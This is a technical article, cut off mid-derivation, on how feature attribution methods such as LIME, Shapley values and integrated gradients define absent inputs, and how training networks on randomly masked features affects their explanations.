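# Neural networks with missing input features, and what their robustness means for attribution methods

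## What it means for an input feature to be absent

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with many parts, or features, such as the columns of a patient's record, the words of a review or the patches of a photograph, and returns a number, such as the probability of a disease. An attribution method scores each feature by its contribution to that number. A large positive score means the feature raised the output, a large negative score means it lowered the output, and a score near zero means it made little difference.

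In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can use this list to judge whether to trust the prediction. To test such explanations, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that it in effect detected snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the images the explanations highlighted, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

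Saying that a network labelled a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in it implies a claim about how the network would label the same photograph without the snow. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes the general point that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. This comparison is difficult for a neural network because a network is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with a fixed number of inputs, and it is undefined if one is missing. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, all of which have to deal with this problem. They need what the paper calls a subset function, $F(x_S)$, whose output depends only on the features in a chosen subset $S$ and which agrees with $f$ when $S$ contains all the features.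 Many such functions exist for any given $f$, and ordinary training does not determine which one to use.

### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the network in the neighbourhood of one input by a model simple enough to read. It describes the input by a string of ones, one for each word or image patch. It then draws random strings $z'$ in which some of the ones have become zeros, builds the masked input $z$ that corresponds to each string, and records the network's output $f(z)$. Finally it fits a linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ to these outputs by minimising

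$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2,$$

where the weight $\pi(z')$ is larger for masked inputs that lie closer to the original. A limit on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short, and the coefficients $w_i$ are the scores.

The step from the string $z'$ to the masked input $z$ defines what it means for a feature to be absent. For text, LIME sets the word's count to zero. For photographs, it paints the patch grey. For tables, as Covert and colleagues describe, it draws a replacement at random, and if the column has only a few discrete values, it excludes the original one. In a yes/no column, removing "no fatigue" therefore means entering "fatigue". Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature, since the result still depends on the original value.

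Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players, and a function $v(S)$ gives the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. With $N$ for the full set of features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

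The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$, so the Shapley value is the feature's average effect over all orders. Suppose a flu model gives a probability of 0.10 when it has no information about the patient, 0.40 with fever alone, 0.30 with cough alone and 0.80 with both. Fever adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after cough, so its Shapley value is 0.40. Cough adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after fever, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.10 and 0.80. But an ordinary model provides only the 0.80. The other three probabilities are for a patient whose fever, cough or both are unknown, and somebody has to decide how to compute them.

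Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values for attribution, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, they defined $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average output over all inputs that share the known values. This average is hard to compute, so they simplified it by making assumptions. If the features are independent, the missing values can be filled in from other examples, regardless of the known values in this one. If the model is also linear, the missing values can be replaced with the features' averages. Each simplification defines absence differently, and when the assumptions don't hold, the three definitions give different answers.

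Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, does not delete features one by one. It starts from a reference input $x'$, which the literature on this method calls the baseline and which plays the part of the replacement value, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$. With a black image as $x'$, the path looks like a photograph fading in from black. Along the way the method accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature:

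$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The gradients are integrated along a path because the gradient at the input itself can be misleading. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of $x$. The path from 0 to 2 includes the rise, so the integral correctly attributes the output of 1 to $x$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path usually approximates the integral well enough.

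The scores satisfy a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it holds for every baseline and so doesn't help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and has a near-zero output. They suggest a black image for object recognition. For text, they suggest replacing each word's vector with zeros, though they acknowledge that the result doesn't correspond to any valid text.

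### A blood-sugar reading of zero

Zero is a common default for absent features, but it can misrepresent the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels et al., 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a model of hospital data has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting blood sugar to zero to remove it creates a record of a patient whose reading would be fatal, rather than one whose reading is unknown.

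If a patient really had a blood sugar reading of zero, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ would be zero, and blood sugar would receive no attribution for the prediction of high risk, whatever the gradients along the path. If a patient has an ordinary reading and differs from the baseline only in blood sugar, then by completeness blood sugar receives the whole difference between this patient's predicted risk and the risk at a reading of zero, so an ordinary reading appears strongly protective.

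In images, the same factor makes integrated gradients give no credit to pixels that match the baseline colour. Sturmfels and colleagues computed scores for Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. With a black baseline, the scores for a picture of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. The formula is working as intended, because a baseline exists so that absent features get no credit. The problem arises because one pixel value has to represent both "black" and "nothing known here", and no formula can distinguish two meanings that share the same number.

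Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives, each with its own assumption. The image farthest from the original in pixel values still contains a good deal of information about the original. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to the human eye, but using it as the baseline gives fine detail higher scores than smooth areas, and Covert and colleagues add that blurring doesn't remove large objects such as mountains. Random noise matches some pixels of the input by chance, and those pixels then receive no attribution. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data avoids the worst of these problems but takes more computation. It also requires choosing a distribution instead of a value, and Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether they have only postponed the problem.

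In medicine, the appropriate replacement for a missing feature may depend on what a clinician would regard as normal. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes comparing a patient's data with a generated "normal" counterpart, and reports more localised and clinically relevant scores than conventional baselines on three medical data sets. This comparison is sensible for explaining what makes a patient look ill. But a normal value is not necessarily the right stand-in for an unknown one, since a doctor who has not seen a test result does not assume that it was normal.

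### Hidden features and missing values

The examples so far involve removal, which many papers call ablation, in which the explainer knows every value and hides some of them on purpose. A missing value is a gap in the data, left because nobody took the measurement, it was lost from the record, or a sensor stopped sending. A negative finding, such as "no fatigue" in the flu example, differs from both because the model receives it as a known value and can use it as evidence like any other.

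Removing a feature differs from having a missing value in two ways that matter in practice. First, an explainer can put a removed value back and compare the two outputs, but when a value is missing there is no full prediction to compare with. Second, real data may lack a value for a reason, such as a doctor seeing no need for a test. An explainer usually hides features at random or goes through every order of removing them, so the pattern of hidden features gives no information about the patient.

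The two share the same mathematics. In both cases someone wants a prediction from $x_S$, the features that remain, and Covert and colleagues observe that a subset function is also a way to handle missing data. The same mistakes are possible too. If a program fills the empty cells of a table with zeros before passing it to a hospital model, it creates the blood-sugar problem without any explainer, and the result is a wrong prediction about a real patient.

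### Two senses of robustness

The claim that a good model should be robust to missing features is ambiguous, because "robust" can have two conflicting meanings.

In one sense, a model is robust if its prediction stays the same when features disappear. Complete robustness of this kind would make attribution pointless. If $v(S)$ is the same for every subset $S$, every difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is zero, and so is every score. LIME would fit a linear function to a constant, so every coefficient except the intercept would be zero. Integrated gradients would give scores that add up to zero, and each score would be zero if the output were also constant at all the inputs in between. The flu model would also report a probability of 0.80 for a patient about whom it had no information, which would be undesirable.

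In the other sense, which this report uses from here on, missing-feature robustness means that the model makes the best prediction the remaining features allow. The model's output should change when evidence disappears. If cough is hidden, the model should give the probability of flu among patients with a fever, and if every feature is hidden, it should give the overall rate of flu. Its output for the subset $S$ should be the conditional prediction $p(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$, the probability of each outcome $Y$ given only the features in $S$.

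Training can target the conditional prediction directly. Covert and colleagues describe a method called INVASE, which trains a model on inputs with some features replaced by zeros. They note that with the usual loss function for classifiers, the model's output for a masked input approximates this prediction. For example, suppose that 40% of the patients for whom the model receives only a fever as input have flu. If it outputs a probability $q$ of flu for them, its average loss is $-0.4\log q - 0.6\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at the true proportion, $q = 0.4$. A model trained this way can also learn that the zeros mean "missing" rather than a measured value of zero. It may still confuse the two if real zeros occur in the same column, so a symbol that never appears as a genuine value is safer.

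This target resembles the conditional expectation of Lundberg and Lee, but they average an existing model's outputs over plausible values of the hidden features, while the conditional prediction concerns the outcome itself. The two coincide if the model's full predictions are exactly right, so that $f(x) = p(Y \mid X = x)$, because averaging the correct probabilities over everything unknown gives the correct probability given what is known. If the model has systematic errors, the two differ, because the average includes those errors, as it should if the aim is to explain that model. A model with missing-feature robustness makes its own prediction for each subset of features. That prediction may be better, but for the same reason it may be less informative about how the model treats complete inputs.

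### Four sources of ambiguity

Respectable attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) shows the scores from five methods side by side for photographs of Dalmatians, and the differences are large. Such disagreements can come from the replacement value, the model's behaviour on masked inputs it was not trained on, the choice of model, or the rule that turns outputs into scores.

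The replacement value determines what "without this feature" means, so it can change which features get credit. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares versions of the Shapley value that use the same formula and differ only in $v(S)$. In one example, the model computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$. Almost all the data have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, and the input to explain is a rare exception with $x=5$ and $y=5$. If $v(S)$ is a conditional expectation, the two features get 11.25 each, because $x=5$ implies $y=5$ in these data. If missing values come from a fixed baseline, $x$ gets zero. Similarly, in real data on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero scores.

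Whether the conditional scores are appropriate depends on the question. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar comparison and describes conditional scores as spreading credit between correlated features, which can feel unnatural when the model does not use one of them. Someone checking whether a loan model uses a forbidden feature needs scores that give unused features zero, but someone who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome may well prefer conditional scores. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods are also highly sensitive to how absent features are replaced in the test.

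Agreeing on a replacement value, such as black patches, does not determine how the model responds to it. If a network was trained only on whole photographs, nothing in its training determined what it should output for an animal with half its body blacked out. Two networks could give the same output for every ordinary photograph and different outputs for every masked one. Such masked inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and they can distort predictions for reasons unrelated to the information removed, an effect known as missingness bias. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this would produce artefacts in Shapley values, which are computed from inputs that mix parts of the original with parts of the baseline. Their own method has a similar problem, because, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the half-faded images on its path are also outside the training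 distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a path from a zero baseline can begin in a region where the training data did not constrain the gradients.

Having several equally accurate models to choose from creates ambiguity even when each model is explained perfectly. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that different network designs can all do well on ImageNet and have very different maps of important pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately added ten artificial features that helped in the training and validation data but were useless in the test data. They retrained pairs of random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, until the two had validation accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other and test accuracies at least 5 points apart. Models that rely on different features should get different explanations, so this ambiguity doesn't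 matter to someone auditing one particular model. It does matter to anyone who reads the scores as a statement about the disease or the animal, because an equally accurate model might have supported a different statement.

Finally, attribution methods differ in the rule that turns $v(S)$ into scores. In the flu example, the four probabilities were 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80, and the Shapley values were 0.40 for fever and 0.30 for cough. The leave-one-out score, which is the drop in output when only that feature is removed, is 0.50 for fever and 0.40 for cough. These scores add up to more than the total change of 0.70 because each includes the full benefit of having both symptoms together. LIME's rule also differs from the Shapley rule. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit like LIME's yields exactly the Shapley values for one particular choice of the weights $\pi(z')$, and that LIME uses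 different weights.

The disagreement can be starker, as with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider at the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zero for both features. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is always the smaller number on the way to the input and alone determines the output. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, since neither can raise the minimum while the other is at zero. Integrated gradients uses outputs at intermediate inputs as well as the values $v(S)$, while the Shapley value uses only $v(S)$. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems somewhat subjective.

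Researchers have tried to settle the matter with axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have, such as giving zero to a feature that the model ignores. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of them, but the theorem takes $v(S)$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore say that the variety of definitions of $v(S)$ in use makes the uniqueness meaningless. Integrated gradients also had uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples, and it proves new versions under different sets of axioms. Schut and colleagues constructed a family of methods with integrated gradients at one end and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline at the other. They showed that every member satisfies the same eight axioms, so those eight give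 no basis for choosing between the methods.

In theory, missing-feature robustness should remove some of this ambiguity. If training has fixed the output for every masked input, explanations no longer reflect untrained behaviour, and the replacement value just means "unknown". Robustness cannot determine the rule for assigning scores, because the four flu probabilities allow several pairs of scores however well the model estimates them. It may narrow the choice among equally accurate models, since fewer of them may also predict well from partial inputs, but this is harder to say in advance. The nine cases that follow, from a model with two features to systems with several sensors, test which of the four sources of ambiguity missing-feature robustness removes.

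## Two duplicate features: how training with deletions changes what a model relies on

The ambiguity that comes from having several equally accurate models is easiest to see when two features are exact copies of each other. Suppose a data set records the same quantity in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both equal the target $z$, which has mean zero and variance one. A linear model outputs

$$b_1x_1+b_2x_2=(b_1+b_2)z,$$

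so it predicts perfectly whenever its two weights sum to one. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all do.

Suppose we replace a removed feature with its mean, which is zero here. In a linear model, the Shapley value, integrated gradients and the leave-one-out score then all give feature $j$ the score $b_jx_j$. The scores still depend on how the model divides the weight between the two copies. The weights (1, 0) give $x_1$ a score of $z$ and $x_2$ a score of zero, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give each copy $z/2$, and the weights (3, −2) give them $3z$ and $-2z$, which makes the second copy look like evidence against the prediction.

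More data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because the three models give the same output whenever the copies match. Their outputs differ when a feature is masked. With $x_2$ set to its mean, they are $z$, $z/2$ and $3z$. The last is three times too large, even though $x_1$ alone contains all the information the model needs.

### How ordinary training picks one of the models

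Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Since the two copies are always equal, every adjustment changes $b_1$ and $b_2$ by the same amount, so the difference $b_1-b_2$ never changes. Training that starts from (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0), and training from (2.5, −2.5) ends at (3, −2). The explanation therefore depends only on the starting weights, whatever the order of the training examples.

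Something similar happens in real networks, whose features overlap without being exact copies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks of nearly equal accuracy that differ in one source of randomness. Networks with different starting weights often had markedly different attribution profiles, while networks that differed only in the order of the training examples tended to have more similar ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same feature's score had opposite signs in models of nearly identical accuracy.

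*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, turns this observation into a theorem. If $x_1$ scores higher in one training run and $x_2$ scores higher in another, no ranking of the features can match each model's scores, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. The proof takes only a few lines. The theorem is close to a restatement of the problem, so its practical importance depends on how often such reversals occur. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

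Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the sizes of their scores, so that interchangeable features get equal scores. Averaging doesn't change the deployed model, whereas masked training changes its weights. If the deployed model has the weights (3, −2), its output still triples when $x_2$ is missing, even though the averaged scores for the two features are equal.

### Removing features during training

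Suppose that during training each feature is absent with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that its mean takes its place. All features have mean zero, so the masked input is $\tilde x_j=m_jx_j$, where $m_j$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The least-squares weights minimise the average of $(y-\sum_j b_j\tilde x_j)^2$, where $y$ is the target. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

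$$\sum_k E[\tilde x_j\tilde x_k]\,b_k=E[\tilde x_j y]\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

Masking changes the averages in this equation by different factors. Two different features both survive with probability $(1-p)^2$, so their covariance $C_{jk}$ shrinks by that factor. A feature's variance $C_{jj}$ shrinks only by $1-p$, and so does its covariance $c_j$ with the target, since the target is never hidden. Let $D$ be the matrix that keeps the diagonal of $C$ and has zeros elsewhere. The equations become

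$$\bigl[(1-p)^2C+p(1-p)D\bigr]b=(1-p)c,$$

and dividing by $1-p$ leaves

$$\bigl[(1-p)C+pD\bigr]b=c.$$

For the duplicate features, every entry of $C$ and $c$ is 1, so the two equations are $b_1+(1-p)b_2=1$ and $(1-p)b_1+b_2=1$. Subtracting one from the other gives $p(b_1-b_2)=0$. For any $p$ above zero the weights must therefore be equal, and each is

$$b_1=b_2=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

Even a small removal probability makes the solution unique, so the starting weights no longer matter. But the predictions are no longer perfect. At $p=0.5$ both weights are 2/3, so the output is $\tfrac43z$ when nothing is missing, a third too large. With one copy missing it is $\tfrac23z$, a third too small. These errors occur because the weights are fixed. The weight for $x_1$ should be 1 when $x_2$ is absent, but the two weights should sum to 1 when both copies are present, and least squares gives a compromise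 between these requirements.

The table compares the four sets of weights. The last column gives the average squared error when each copy is absent half the time, including the quarter of cases in which both are absent and every model outputs zero.

| Weights | Output with both copies | Output with $x_1$ only | Output with $x_2$ only | Average squared error at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $z$ | $z$ | 0 | 0.50 |
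| (0.5, 0.5) | $z$ | $0.5z$ | $0.5z$ | 0.375 |
| (3, −2) | $z$ | $3z$ | $-2z$ | 3.50 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | $1.33z$ | $0.67z$ | $0.67z$ | 0.333 |

As the number of copies grows, the error falls on masked inputs and rises on complete ones. With $k$ copies, the same calculation gives each a weight of $1/[1+(k-1)(1-p)]$. For ten copies at $p=0.5$, the average squared error on masked inputs falls to 0.09, because nearly every masked input keeps about half the copies and the weights are fitted to that number. On a complete input, the same model outputs $1.82z$ instead of $z$.

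The gain on masked inputs also appears in practice. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) describes predictors trained for random blanking of features. On images of handwritten digits with some pixels switched off, they did better than standard predictors and better than an earlier method designed for the worst possible choice of missing pixels.

### A penalty on contributions that cancel

The equation for $b$ comes from Liu, Najmi and Sundararajan (2020), in *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation*. They wanted to know what kind of regularisation masked training performs, that is, which models it favours among those that fit the data. Their first theorem covers replacement by the mean. As the number of masked training examples grows, the least-squares weights approach those that minimise the ordinary squared error on complete inputs plus $p$ times the penalty

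$$-n\sum_{j\neq k}\operatorname{cov}(b_jx_j,\,b_kx_k),$$

where $n$ is the number of original examples. The product $b_jx_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to a linear prediction, so Liu and colleagues call this the Contribution Covariance Penalty. It is positive when contributions tend to cancel and negative, in effect a reward, when they reinforce each other.

For the duplicate features, the penalty per example is $-2b_1b_2$. It comes to 12 for the weights (3, −2), zero for (1, 0) and −0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), the lowest value for any weights that sum to one. The full objective is

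$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2-2p\,b_1b_2.$$

The second term favours equal weights and also explains the overshoot. Raising both weights above one half reduces accuracy only slightly at first, while the second term lowers the loss by more, so the minimum lies at $1/(2-p)$. Liu and colleagues note that equal contributions from nearly identical features are desirable for robustness, and that if the features are uncorrelated, the penalty vanishes and the weights are those of ordinary least squares for any $p$. Masked training therefore changes the weights only when features share information. As $p$ approaches 1, each weight approaches its value in a regression on that feature alone. Here that value is 1 for each copy, so the prediction with both copies present approaches $2z$.

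The second theorem concerns inverted input dropout, the version that common software libraries implement. It replaces a removed feature with zero, whatever its mean, and multiplies the surviving features by $1/(1-p)$ during training to keep the average input unchanged. This small change leads to a different penalty,

$$\sum_j(v_j+\mu_j^2)\,b_j^2,$$

with a factor of $p/(1-p)$ in front, where $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the variance and mean of feature $j$. Liu and colleagues call it the Modified L2 Penalty, after the L2 penalty of ridge regression, which adds up the squared weights. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) derives the same weights from another starting point: they minimise the worst-case error when an opponent may choose, within limits, how random factors distort the features.

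Inverted dropout penalises every large weight, whether or not its contribution cancels another. It shrinks the weight of a single uncorrelated feature to $1-p$ times the ordinary value, while mean replacement leaves that weight unchanged. The dropout penalty also depends on the feature's mean, $\mu_j$. A temperature has a much larger mean in kelvins than in degrees Celsius, so it incurs a larger penalty in kelvins, although the information is the same. Liu and colleagues call this effect undesirable.

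For the duplicate features, inverted dropout gives each copy a weight of $(1-p)/(2-p)$, which is 1/3 at $p=0.5$. Software scales the features up only during training, so the output for a complete input is $\tfrac23z$, which is a third too low. Deletion without scaling gives an output that is a third too high, although both methods remove the same features equally often.

### Three tabular data sets

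No such formula exists for the weights of a deep network, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the same tendencies appear in experiments. They used credit records (9,861 rows, 24 features) to predict a risk score, census records (48,842 rows, 14 features) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a telephone company's customer records (7,043 rows, 21 features) to predict whether a customer would leave. The networks had from 0 to 10 hidden layers of 100 units each, and the researchers ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

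To measure the penalties in a network, they replaced each contribution $b_jx_j$ with the feature's integrated-gradients score, using the feature means as the baseline. They replaced each weight with the average gradient along the path, which is that score divided by the feature's distance from its mean. In a linear model, both substitutes equal the originals.

The penalties changed as the theorems predict. Under mean replacement, the Contribution Covariance Penalty fell as the removal probability rose, in all three data sets and at every depth. Inverted dropout lowered the Modified L2 Penalty, whereas mean replacement raised it.

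Test performance declined as the removal probability increased, except for a slight, insignificant improvement at low probabilities on the census data. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the probability by checking performance on held-out data, as with other forms of regularisation. In the linear case, overshoot on complete inputs explains part of such a loss. A deep network may lose accuracy for other reasons, and the experiments do not distinguish between the possible causes.

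A lower penalty means the features' scores cancel less. It doesn't show that the networks are robust to missing features, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the networks' outputs on masked inputs with the best predictions possible from those inputs. A network could in principle do much better than the linear model. For example, a small network can compute $\max(x_1,x_2,0)+\min(x_1,x_2,0)$, which outputs $z$ when both copies are present or when either one is replaced by zero.

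### Giving the model the mask

A more general solution is to tell the model which features are missing. It then receives $m_1$ and $m_2$ along with the masked values, and can compute

$$f=\frac{\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2}{\max(1,\,m_1+m_2)}.$$

This function outputs $z$ if either copy is present. If both are absent, it outputs zero, the mean of the target. Its average squared error at $p=0.5$ is 0.25, the lowest any model can achieve, because all of the error comes from cases with no information about $z$.

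To benefit from the mask, the model has to make the weight on one copy depend on whether the other is present, which requires a non-linear model. Adding $m_1$ and $m_2$ as two more columns in a linear regression would not help, because the mask by itself carries no information about $z$, so both columns would get a weight of zero.

Statisticians studying missing values reached the same conclusion. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) gives the best predictor for data from a linear model. This predictor keeps the weights for the observed features and replaces each missing feature with its expected value given the observed ones. Even the weights (3, −2) then give the right output when $x_2$ is missing, because the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1=z$ is $z$, and $3z-2z=z$.

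Without such filling in, a linear model can be inconsistent, meaning that its predictions need not approach the best possible ones as the data grow. According to the summary in *Random features models* (2024), Le Morvan and colleagues showed in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) that replacing missing values with zero and then fitting a linear model is generally inconsistent. With the duplicate features, the error stays at 0.333 when 0.25 is achievable. The gap matters less when there are many features. *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (2023) proves that, for values missing completely at random, the bias from filling in zeros then resembles that of ridge regression, which practitioners commonly accept.

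*Random features models* points out that the best predictor may require a separate regression for every pattern of missing values, or $2^d$ regressions for $d$ features. With twenty features, there are more than a million patterns. A network trained on random masks is trained to make all of these predictions with one set of parameters.

### Why both leave-one-out scores are zero

With the mask-aware model, the value of every subset is settled: $v(\emptyset)=0$ and $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=z$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ averages its effect over the two possible orders:

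$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(z-0)+\tfrac12(z-z)=\tfrac z2,$$

and by symmetry $x_2$ also gets $z/2$. The leave-one-out score of each copy is $v(\{1,2\})$ minus the value of the other copy alone, $z-z=0$. Two standard scoring rules, applied to the same four numbers, attribute the whole prediction to the features or none of it. The ordinary linear models showed no such disagreement, since both rules gave $b_jx_j$. Making the model robust removed the ambiguity about $v(S)$ and, in this example, brought out the ambiguity in the rule.

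*MSNN-LINet* (2026) reports a similar fall in leave-one-out scores for a network that combines several streams of input. With ordinary training, the network reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but individual streams reached only about 20%, and their leave-one-out scores were 75 to 80 percentage points. After training in which whole streams were sometimes absent, individual streams reached 55 to 65%, and their scores fell to between 9 and 15 points. The streams had become more informative on their own while their scores fell, so a low score did not mean that a stream was useless.

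Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values handle this kind of redundancy properly. Williamson and Feng, in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020), argue that they do, because two predictive copies get the same positive value where earlier measures would give both zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Feature Importance* (2023), are not convinced. They measure a feature's importance over a whole population, as the rise in squared error after dropping the feature and refitting the regression. Suppose an outcome depends on one feature with weight $\beta$, and that feature is one of $d$ identical features with variance one. Its leave-one-out score is zero and its Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which is close to zero when $d$ is large. A feature that the regression formula does not use can still get a large Shapley value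 if it duplicates features that the formula does use.

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a leave-one-out score divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this ratio recovers the feature's squared weight, even for close copies. For exact copies, the ratio is zero divided by zero. They had accepted this limit in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), writing that singling out one of several perfectly correlated variables "should be an impossible inferential task".

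The dispute is easier to resolve once the purpose of the score is clear. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that leave-one-out measures suit decisions about which features to collect or keep, where shared information is redundant, but explaining a prediction may require dividing that information among the features that carry it. A hospital that wants to stop paying for one of two identical tests should use the leave-one-out score, which is correctly zero for each test. But the score is valid for only one removal at a time, because dropping both tests would lose the information they share.

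*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) adapts the Shapley calculation to feature selection by taking a feature's smallest effect over all orders instead of its average. In the paper's example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so all three features appear useful. The minimum effects are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identifies $X_3$ as sufficient. This works because a single smallest set of features preserves the prediction. With exact copies there are two such sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, and the minimum rule gives both features zero.

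Removing the copies together avoids the mistake, since the output then falls from $z$ to zero. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied this test to models that answer questions about long documents, in which a sentence may repeat a figure from a chart. They first hid only the passage that the benchmark lists as the source of the answer, then every passage they had found that states the same fact. Where such a copy existed, 41 to 56% of correct answers, depending on the model, survived the first removal but not the second. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but the drop was clear for all four models. An evaluator who hid only the listed passage would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document.

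As Yuan and colleagues point out, neither test identifies which copy the model used, and the same is true of the two features here. The mask-aware model above averages the copies when both are present. Another model could output $x_1$ when it is present and $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is missing. The two models agree on $v(S)$ for every subset, so they have the same Shapley values and leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients, with the mask fixed at "both present", distinguishes them. It gives $z/2$ to each copy in the averaging model, but $z$ to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ in the other. The difference matters in practice if $x_1$ is present but wrong, because an error of 1 in $x_1$ shifts the averaging model's prediction by 0.5 and the other model's by 1.

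## Networks trained on random subsets of their inputs

One can write a mask-aware model for two features by hand, but a photograph cut into 196 patches has $2^{196}$ subsets, about $10^{59}$, so a network has to learn to predict from them. The usual method is to hide a random subset of the features in each training example, give the network the mask as an input so that it can distinguish missing features from present ones, and otherwise train normally. If the masks are drawn independently of the data and every subset can occur, the ideal output for each subset is the conditional prediction.

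### Why random masks lead to the conditional prediction

Let $m$ be the mask, $x\odot m$ the input with its hidden features set to zero, and $f_y(x\odot m,m)$ the probability that the network gives to outcome $y$. Training minimises the average cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome:

$$E_{M,X,Y}\bigl[-\log f_Y(X\odot M,\,M)\bigr].$$

In an appendix to *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues work out which function achieves the minimum. If the mask $M$ is independent of the data, the loss splits into one term for each mask:

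$$\sum_m p(m)\;E_{X,Y}\bigl[-\log f_Y(X\odot m,\,m)\bigr].$$

Because the network receives $m$, it can in principle behave as a different function for each mask, so we can minimise each term separately. Take a mask that keeps the features in $S$, and consider all the examples that share the values $x_S$. They look identical to the network, which must give them all the same output $f$. Its average loss on them is

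$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log f_y \;=\; H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_S)\bigr)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_S)\,\|\,f\bigr).$$

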